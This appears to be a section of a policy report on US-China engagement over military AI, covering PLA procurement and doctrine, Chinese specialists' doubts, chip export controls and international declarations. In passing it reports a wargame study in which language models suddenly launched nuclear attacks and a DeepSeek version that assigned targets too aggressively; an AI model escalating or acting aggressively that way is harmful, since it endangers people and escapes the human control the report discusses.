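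RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses permissive action links as a precedent but considers risk-management procedures and incident reporting safer than technical cooperation, because help with safety might also advance China's abilities. Sheehan would go further and share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, or discuss them more generally if the details proved too risky. He would not let China trade safety measures for chips, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work.

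If Ding is right, RAND's caution has a drawback, because procedures without technical contact will transfer only the simpler methods. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It reports that Chinese AI companies acknowledged Western practices for defining and testing dangerous abilities but had not systematically adopted them. The companies may have lacked the know-how or simply a reason to adopt them, and more contact would help only if they lacked the know-how. The exchange of testing practices that the two governments planned in 2026 might help show which they lacked.

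Scientists from several countries are more optimistic in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They argue that some safety advances give little competitive advantage, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. But such cooperation on AI is still limited. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes joint testing and shared assessment tools as preliminary, and reports that international assessments of the most serious risks have few participants.

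The comparison with aircraft makers works less well for armed forces. A crash frightens passengers away from flying in general, so Boeing has a reason to want Airbus planes to be safe. A navy, however, may be content for its rival's missiles to miss, and has a reason to help only where a failure would also endanger its own side, such as an armed drone firing without orders in peacetime.

For that kind of failure, the 1962 speech may be a better model than the laboratory exchanges. The Pentagon could publish the principle of an authorisation lock or an automatic abort and leave the PLA to build its own version. Chinese engineers would not have to trust American software that might contain a hidden switch, and the Americans could keep the workings of their drones secret. But the PLA would also have to solve the hard parts alone, such as making the abort work reliably while an enemy is jamming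 the drone.

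## How the Chinese military is adopting AI, and its own reasons for caution

Chinese engineers might add an authorisation lock or an automatic abort to their drones without American prompting, because unreliable weapons make defeat more likely. Judging whether the United States caused such a change therefore requires an estimate of what the PLA would do without American influence. The PLA would probably keep buying AI to find targets and advise commanders, keep a human commander formally in charge, and try to test its systems better. It would have much less reason to publish its rules, report accidents to other countries, or limit the autonomy of weapons that lose contact with their operators.

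### The idea of "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese doctrine describes three overlapping stages of modernization. Mechanization gives the armed forces modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, informatization links them through networks, and intelligentization adds AI to interpret the information and suggest how to act on it. In an attack on a warship, for example, a mechanized force has the missile, and an informatized force can also send the ship's position from a satellite to the launcher. An intelligentized force would also have software that picks out the warship among fishing boats, predicts its course and recommends which launcher should fire.

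Xi called for faster progress towards this in 2017, and in 2020 the Party set a goal of advancing all three stages together by 2027. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, considers the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* the turning point in doctrine. That book, from China's National Defense University, treats intelligentized war as the main model of future conflict. In July 2026 Xi again urged wider military use of autonomous systems and AI, according to Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian site summarising a Bloomberg report.

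As of 2024, the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would fight such a war, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024). Outsiders therefore have to infer much of its plan from what it buys.

### What the PLA asks companies for

The most detailed evidence comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies the PLA's procurement notices. Its first large study covered more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, according to The Record's *China's PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. The 343 contracts that Stokes cited came from that study. Software for command and automated targeting was the rarest of the seven kinds of AI in those contracts.

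In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keywords and a language model, and checked some of the model's output by hand. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That is very little for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year, so the expensive programmes are probably secret. But activity is growing. The PLA published 1,249 such notices between May and December 2024, up from 1,039 in the same months of 2023.

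Most of the top contractors are still state-owned companies and research institutes with military ties. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that report no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. Many of the people who write the PLA's software may therefore also write software for civilian customers.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. A language model translated the requests, and the researchers read a large share of them, checking the original Chinese where it mattered. The PLA wanted software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, to recognise submarines by their sound, and to track ships by combining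 satellite, radar and video data. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding and tracking targets, and few covered the later steps of an attack.

This fits the view that the PLA mainly wants AI to help people make decisions, though the most sensitive projects would not appear in public notices. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether any product worked or entered service. Other researchers would struggle to check their findings because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

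Many requests set a deadline of three to six months, which suits a prototype but leaves little time to test software at night, in fog and under jamming.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that anyone can download and adapt. Two months later a military unit in Anhui province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and be capable of "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

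Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek (Taiwan News) and could not verify all of those Cheung had seen (Reuters in the Taipei Times, 2025). Even the higher number is small for a platform that carries around 25,000 notices a day. The documents are good evidence that the PLA is interested in DeepSeek, but weak evidence that ordinary units depend on it.

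Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA very likely uses models from companies other than DeepSeek for intelligence work, including Alibaba and Zhipu in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States. A laboratory at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has built "Aiwu LLM+", which Defense One (2025) describes as a language model with an assistant interface for planning tasks.

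Hardware is easier to see, but a drone's appearance reveals little about its autonomy. China showed the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, at its National Day parade in October 2019, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. It is also developing the FH-97A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside a piloted fighter. The arms maker NORINCO has shown an autonomous support vehicle that Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* links to DeepSeek. In February 2024, Stokes judged that no Chinese weapon appeared to have meaningful AI-based autonomy, but that was almost three years ago.

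### Doubts among Chinese specialists

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence-industry engineers 16, and academics outside the military 12. The other 11 listed different affiliations or none.

Their most basic worry is data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are tamer than real combat, so software trained on them may behave differently in battle. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Others thought the confusion of battle and enemy deception would make even wartime data hard to label correctly.

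Chinese authors also worry about testing. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, but they also describe problems that China could fix, such as missing standards and too few dedicated test sites. Some want standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles. Others point out that testing one drone is not enough, because it may fail only once it joins a swarm.

Several authors distrust AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, and one warned specifically against using them in nuclear command or early warning. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites also thought military AI could make pre-emptive strikes more likely and escalation harder to control. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* presents this fear as widespread among Chinese defence experts.

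This caution may well be widespread, but Bresnick's sample cannot show how common it is. He found the articles by searching for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which favours authors who think about escalation. He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasonably, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. But an engineer who recommends better sensors may just want funding for them. On the other hand, the authors were writing for Chinese colleagues and had little reason to mislead foreigners.

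Later writing about DeepSeek suggests that the doubts have lasted. In the papers that Cheung and Lau collected, military researchers complained that one version of the model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They also found that some tests used too few cases to support firm conclusions. Because these complaints are about a product the PLA is trying out, they are more convincing than general remarks about risk.

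Most of these authors still want China to build the weapons. Their concerns give the PLA a strong reason to improve its systems but much less reason to reassure anyone else.

| Chinese concern | What the PLA would probably do anyway | What it has little reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic data | Run harder exercises, simulate combat, use methods that need less data | Reveal where its software fails |
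| Poor testing | Set standards and build test sites | Publish pass marks or admit observers |
| Opaque advice | Require a commander's approval | Prove that the commander can really refuse |
| Escalation | Keep nuclear decisions with political leaders | Tell a rival promptly about a malfunction |

### A commander who cannot be replaced

The old principle that "the Party commands the gun" gives the Party its own reason to limit the authority of machines. For example, researchers at the National Defense University's joint operations college built an AI commander but kept it strictly inside the laboratory, according to BGR's *Chinese scientists create the first AI military commander the world has ever* (2024). They gave it supreme authority in computer wargames, partly because too few human commanders were available to take part, as EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military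 Commander* reported.

The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, regularly defends human command. On New Year's Eve 2024, it printed an article saying that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment" (quoted in The Star, *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). To measure how often the paper makes this point, Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles for set phrases. He found 45 articles in 2018 that gave a human commander the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. Articles about AI and command roughly tripled over the same period, so the increase mostly reflects growing coverage of the subject rather than greater insistence on human command.

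Surprisingly, the newspaper seldom defends human command by appealing to the Party. Lim found that military arguments outnumbered political ones by well over 20 to one. The usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because military and political arguments are hard to separate in an army that belongs to the Party. The Central Military Commission controls the newspaper, so the articles are reliable evidence of the official line but not of what officers think.

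China's diplomats made the same commitment abroad in December 2021, when they submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. The paper says that weapons should stay under human control, that people should be able to halt them at any time, and that states should train operators and avoid immature technology that could do serious harm. It also urges states not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. These principles overlap a good deal with the Political Declaration, but Washington launched the declaration more than a year later, so it cannot have caused China's general support for human control. The paper sets no test standards and provides no way to check compliance.

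Little in the public record connects these principles to orders inside the PLA. In September 2026 China's defence minister called for more international oversight of AI, according to Infox (2026). Two weeks later *PLA Daily* published *军规先于算法* (2026), or "Military rules before algorithms". It argues that better technology does not automatically produce fighting power, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. These arguments do not give officers a rule on when a drone needs permission to fire.

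### Reasons to leave more to machines

Chinese officers also have reasons to hand more decisions to software, including speed. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control (CNAS, 2021). Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a journal in 2026 that algorithms should draw up the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to a summary by Internetua that leaves unclear which decisions Zhu meant. Other researchers proposed in the same journal that people and machines make decisions together.

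Unreliable communications may matter even more. CSET's first study suggested that the PLA might make up for weaknesses in its networks by putting AI on weapons so that they can act partly or wholly on their own. Some of the authors Bresnick read recommend greater autonomy for this reason. An underwater drone can hardly communicate over long distances, so its designers must decide in advance what it may do when it can't reach an operator. The pressure for autonomy is therefore strongest in a real war, when software trained on data from exercises is least reliable.

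The PLA also has doubts about its officers, who have little or no combat experience. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes wargaming software and predictive models as a substitute for that experience. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision aids partly because it does not trust its officers' judgement. Lim objects that *PLA Daily* gives almost no support to the idea of replacing commanders. Both could be right, since a captain can follow instructions generated by software and still be formally responsible.

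Decision aids could also move control up the chain of command, because a headquarters that can see what a junior officer sees, along with the computer's recommendation, can make the decision itself. That would satisfy both the Party's wish for control and the principle of human control, but the person deciding would be further from the target and might be supervising many units at once. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, warns that the PLA's centralised habits may keep it from using decision aids well.

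### What the purges do to the data

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, Lim writes, the commission had only two of its seven members left: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

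A leader who distrusts his generals may hope that AI can make up for their failings. Lim thinks the purges will undermine that hope, because frightened officers report what their superiors want to hear. Suppose a brigade has 60 working vehicles out of 100 but reports 90. Software that uses this report to plan an attack will count on 30 vehicles that do not work, and its advice will look more objective than the officer's false report. A system that spots ships in satellite images is less vulnerable to this problem because it does not depend on officers reporting readiness honestly.

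The leadership knows that officers falsify reports. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary regulations that warn against "false war-preparedness" and made-up training results. *PLA Daily* also published 77 articles discussing flawed data for AI in 2025, up from nine in 2018. But Lim found none that said political fear could corrupt the data on which military AI depends. A keyword search might miss a veiled hint, and officers may well see a problem that they cannot mention in print.

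American technical help could do little about this. A visiting engineer can explain how to choose test images, but the method works only if a Chinese officer is willing to report that an expensive system failed.

### Do foreign safety ideas reach the armed forces?

Foreign ideas about AI safety have reached China's civilian experts. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains how, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. A small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese experts later signed an international statement on the risk of extinction and attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, which made the subject more respectable at home.

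After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts created a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Britain and the United States influenced China here through example and persuasion, without threats or a treaty, and the British contributed at least as much as the Americans. The association copied only part of the institutes' role. It represents China abroad but shows few signs of testing AI systems itself, although some of its members test them. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

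The association is a network of universities, research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also offers testing services to the military industry, so it could in principle pass on safety methods. However, Singer and colleagues found little connecting it with AI, and think it may have joined to provide administrative support or represent industry. The PLA's many private suppliers might also bring safety methods into military work. A company that learns to test a civilian model for dangerous behaviour could use the same staff and tools on a military contract, but it would need a customer willing to pay for the extra work.

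Military authors also read foreign research themselves. In January 2025, *PLA Daily* printed *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The article cites Geoffrey Hinton's doubt that less intelligent beings can control more intelligent ones, and a wargame study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. It concludes that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values, using a term from Western safety research.

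Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Even so, the article's translator found no visible follow-up to its warnings, and PLA writing over the next year turned to practical matters such as buying and deploying DeepSeek.

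## Chip export controls since 2022

The PLA adapts commercial models such as DeepSeek's, and companies need thousands of advanced chips to train them. Most of the best chips are American designs, so access to them is the strongest material lever Washington has over Chinese AI. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted that access mainly to limit China's computing power. It has also granted some access in exchange for concessions, but apparently never to make China's weapons safer.

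### What the 2022 rules block

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

The rule added chips above a set performance level, and computers containing them, to the list of goods that need a licence. According to Converge Digest, it also required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers or semiconductor production, and covered some goods made outside the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would have achieved little. The United States claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology, as nearly all advanced chipmakers do.

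The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, justified them on military grounds. In a press release that JD Supra quotes, BIS said China used the restricted items to produce advanced military systems, and it also mentioned faster military decision-making and autonomous military systems. The rule covered every buyer in China because a chip sold to a civilian company could end up in a PLA laboratory. The rule set no conditions that China could meet to regain access to the chips.

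Companies soon found ways around the first version of the controls, which restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that manufacturers could understate the data-exchange speed, or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. Chinese developers could also link large numbers of weaker chips, though this was inefficient. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond what the controls were meant to let China's factories produce.

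In December 2024, the United States extended its export controls to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. It also added 140 organisations to its blacklist (Axios, 2024).

### Two chips that Washington banned and then allowed

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it too. The administration reversed that decision in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

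The much more powerful H200 followed a similar course. Trump agreed to allow sales after meeting Xi in 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications one by one. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how a Taiwanese factory makes the chips, which then enter the United States and incur a 25 per cent tariff before going to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

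Beijing approved the first deliveries of H200 chips in August 2026, but it made each company keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Chinese companies could still use chips abroad by putting them in foreign data centres or renting computing power from other firms.

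On 16 November BIS restricted that route as well, with a rule that BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that a developer needs to train a leading model.

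The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule came when it did partly because of a scandal around Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

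### Few orders, or few import permits?

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the issues the Shenzhen summit left unresolved. Two days before the leaders met, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, but did not say why or for how long.

Chinese companies clearly still want the H200, despite Bessent's remark after the summit about "a paucity of orders" for it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the three months to late October. About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. On the mainland's unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan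 (nearly $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the controls.

Chinese companies want computing power now, while their government wants them to stop depending on the United States. An American offer of chips would therefore appeal much more to Alibaba than to the officials who would have to give something in return.

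### How much computing power China has lost

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The controls do not explain the whole gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

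Chinese factories have replaced only part of the missing supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. CFR reached the same percentage using an assumption deliberately favourable to China, that Huawei would make 2 million chips.

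Smuggling has filled another part. Epoch AI estimated that about 530,000 H100s were smuggled, based on indictments and press investigations into chips that disappeared on their way to legal buyers, and 700,000 based on the number of black-market sellers in China and the amounts they sold. The two estimates overlap enough to be plausible, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling nobody has detected. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

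ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total in two ways, by counting chips and by estimating how much work Chinese AI companies do. The two figures nearly agree, though the author admits that the second involves a good deal of guesswork. The table converts all these quantities into H100s, counting each H200 as one H100 because the two have the same arithmetic speed.

| Computing power | Equivalent in H100 chips | Source |
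|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide output, 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |
| China's total, including rented Western computing | About 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| H20s that China imported before the April 2025 ban | 220,000 | Epoch AI |

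The controls have therefore very probably reduced China's computing power by a large amount, despite smuggling. But Beijing is now also reducing it, by holding back in Hong Kong almost as much computing power as smugglers are thought to have brought in over several years.

### What the PLA needs

It is much less clear that the controls have slowed military AI, because armed forces can do a lot with few chips. A drone can recognise ships with a small processor that export rules for data-centre chips would not cover. Language models need more computing power, but one server with eight H200s has enough memory to run the full version of DeepSeek's R1. Several Chinese internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months, enough for 1,250 such servers per company.

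The PLA's average published AI contract was worth about $256,000, less than the price of one of these servers on the unofficial market even before that price tripled. Most of those contracts were evidently for software or small systems, though secret programmes may need far more computing power.

Organisations the United States has specifically blacklisted have also obtained chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cites a CNAS finding that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was among them. The controls can make such a laboratory pay more and wait longer, but limiting the country's total supply works badly against a buyer that needs few chips and gets priority access to them.

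The controls could slow the PLA more by holding back the civilian models it borrows. But the 2022 rules left a gap, because they allowed sales of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s. Washington closed this gap in October 2023, but DeepSeek could already have bought its chips by then. A chip shortage would matter most for work that needs enormous amounts of computing, such as training new models from scratch or simulating thousands of battles. There is too little public evidence to say how many months, if any, the PLA has lost.

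### Could a chip shortage make weapons safer?

The US government does not appear to have tied relief from the controls to how China tests or supervises its weapons. The reported terms for H200 sales cover approved buyers, a tariff and security conditions. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions.

The controls could still affect safety testing indirectly. Tests use computing power, so a laboratory with too few chips might cut them to save capacity for training. But a PLA unit with only enough chips for a small, specialised model may find that model easier to test than a large general one. Outsiders might not learn of either effect. If the PLA has tightened its testing since 2022, its engineers' distrust of unreliable software is a more direct explanation than a shortage of Nvidia chips. By 2025, more than two years of controls had not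 led China's civilian AI companies to adopt Western safety practices systematically.

### Chips for magnets

The US government has been willing to bargain over chip export controls. When it lifted the restriction on the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the sales were part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision followed trade negotiations and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

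Nothing similar seems to have happened for military AI. Washington extended the controls to memory and more chipmaking tools about two weeks after Xi and Biden agreed on the nuclear pledge in November 2024. In November 2026, the rule on rented computing took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Xi expected easier access to chips in return for either pledge, he did not get it. AsiaOne reported that Bessent told CNBC the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. The dates don't rule out a private offer that Beijing turned down, since such an offer would leave little trace.

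Washington has had other uses for its chips because China can restrict the supply of magnets. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in small, powerful magnets for electric motors, missiles and aircraft. Beijing answered the December 2024 chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and some stopped production lines. Beijing announced much wider controls that October and suspended them after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

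Chinese limits on magnet exports do damage faster than American chip controls, because a factory without magnets may have to stop within weeks, while a laboratory with too few chips falls behind over years. Both countries can eventually find substitutes, but new mines and refineries take years to build. Until then, if the United States threatens to tighten chip controls in response to a Chinese weapon, it risks shortages in its own arms factories, since China could withhold magnets in return. Any concession on chips that Washington makes to get magnets also can't be traded again for something else, such as safety norms for military AI.

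Concern about relations with Beijing may have weakened enforcement too. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Rare earths are an obvious way for Beijing to retaliate, though Trump did not mention them. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

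### Keeping chips back or selling them for something

Washington can't fully use chip export controls both to deny China the technology and to bargain with Beijing, because bargaining requires a willingness to sell chips that a policy of denial would withhold whatever China does. Chips are also awkward to trade for China's agreement to US terms because the buyer keeps them.

Suppose Washington licensed 100,000 H200s in return for a Chinese promise to test armed drones in a certain way. If the PLA broke the promise a year later, American officials could stop the next shipment, but the first 100,000 chips would keep working for years. The civil nuclear agreement of the 1990s gave Washington more leverage over China because China had yet to receive most of the reward.

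Rented computing would be closer to that arrangement. The chips stay in Malaysia or Brazil, and the provider can cut a customer off within hours. The November rule requires licences for the service instead of banning it, so Washington could in principle grant access for a few months at a time. But the customer would be a Chinese company such as ByteDance, and Beijing would have to value that company's access more than its own freedom to decide how the PLA uses AI.

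China would also have to trust the offer. Washington changed its policy on the H20 twice within four months in 2025, and a president who promised Beijing a steady supply might be unable to deliver it if Congress intervened. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that the House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips.

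### A rival that is learning to do without

Chip controls give the United States leverage only to the extent that China can do more with American chips than without them. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI. By 2025 it had 55 per cent, and Chinese companies had 41 per cent (The Decoder, citing the research firm IDC). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. American controls helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor, and Beijing's import limits now do the same.

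China has not caught up, however. Huawei's best chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Beijing is turning away better chips before it has enough of its own, so it evidently accepts slower progress now for the sake of later independence. This choice weakens American leverage sooner than a comparison of chipmaking capacity would suggest.

The United States may regain some leverage from China's need for foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If the company then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese factories also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own before 2030. Beijing might concede more for memory and machines than for finished chips. But selling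 them would also be riskiest for Washington, because they would help China make its own chips and end the dependence that makes the controls effective.

### Does being behind make China more willing to talk?

Defenders of the controls reply that Washington doesn't need to trade chips for safety promises, because the American lead already gives Beijing a reason to negotiate. They have in mind evidence such as Beall's conversations with Chinese advisers. CFR warns that selling H200s could significantly erode the lead, so on this view trading chips for safety would remove China's reason to negotiate. Bessent likewise calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

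China's willingness to talk has varied even though the US has kept its lead in computing power throughout. China suggested cooperating on AI in October 2025, when it was far behind. The chip controls were in force both when Beijing suspended the nuclear arms control talks in 2024 and when Xi agreed to the nuclear pledge later that year. China had endorsed human control of weapons in Geneva ten months before the controls began.

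The next two years may be a better test. If Epoch AI is right about memory, China will fall further behind in computing power by 2028. If defenders of the controls are also right, Beijing should become more willing to discuss how its armed forces test and supervise AI, even without an offer of chips.

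## International rules for military AI

If Beijing becomes more willing to discuss how its armed forces test and supervise AI, it could start by signing one of several existing texts. Wide support for a rule can put pressure on a government that has not accepted it, as China found in 1996 when it was the last country still testing nuclear weapons. Since 2023, the United States has promoted only voluntary common rules for military AI. China endorsed the vaguest text and declined the more detailed ones, and by 2026 the United States was also declining some of those.

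### What endorsing states accept

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) described it as a set of non-binding best practices, based on Pentagon policies, for all military uses of AI, not just weapons. The United States published a revised version with ten measures that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China, Russia and India had not.

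Besides testing, training, senior oversight and a way to switch systems off, endorsing states accept that they should review military AI for legality, reduce unintended bias and give each system a well-defined purpose. Their defence staff should be able to audit the data and design methods used to build each system. They also undertake to make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they carry it out.

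A navy that has endorsed the declaration and buys ship-recognition software should define the software's intended use, such as identifying vessels in coastal waters by day, and test it for that use. But the declaration sets no minimum accuracy, so the navy could accept an error rate of 2 per cent or 20 per cent, and no outsider would see the results. A Chinese endorsement would therefore have been weak evidence of any change in the PLA.

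The February version also said that humans should control every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" would have covered the warning data behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself. The United States left the clause out of the November version.

### Why China stayed out

At the Hague summit, China's representative, Tan Jian, urged countries to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI and to work through the United Nations. China's ambassador Li Song had made a similar case when he presented China's 2021 position paper. According to the South China Morning Post, Li said that great powers especially should "exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems". The Political Declaration assumes that armed forces will build these systems and describes how to do so responsibly, but it does not call for such restraint.

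By signing, China would also have accepted Pentagon policy as an international standard, four months after Washington cut off the country's supply of advanced chips. Beijing gave no detailed public explanation, so this motive is an inference. It is consistent with China's decision, in the same week and the same city, to endorse the summit's own "call to action", which the Dutch and South Korean hosts had sponsored.

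China's different responses to the call to action and the American declaration suggest that Beijing cared who had written them. But the call to action was also much vaguer. It invited governments to keep talking and to develop national strategies, while the declaration described what armed forces should do. China may have objected to who wrote the declaration, what it said or both.

### From 60 endorsements to 35

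| REAIM summit | States endorsing the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 present | Declined | Declined |

The Seoul text, a "blueprint for action", was more specific than the call to action. It restored the clause on human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, Xi accepted a narrower principle on nuclear weapons in a joint pledge with Biden, so he evidently did not object to the idea entirely. He may have preferred to make the commitment with the American president, or disliked the blueprint's wider wording.

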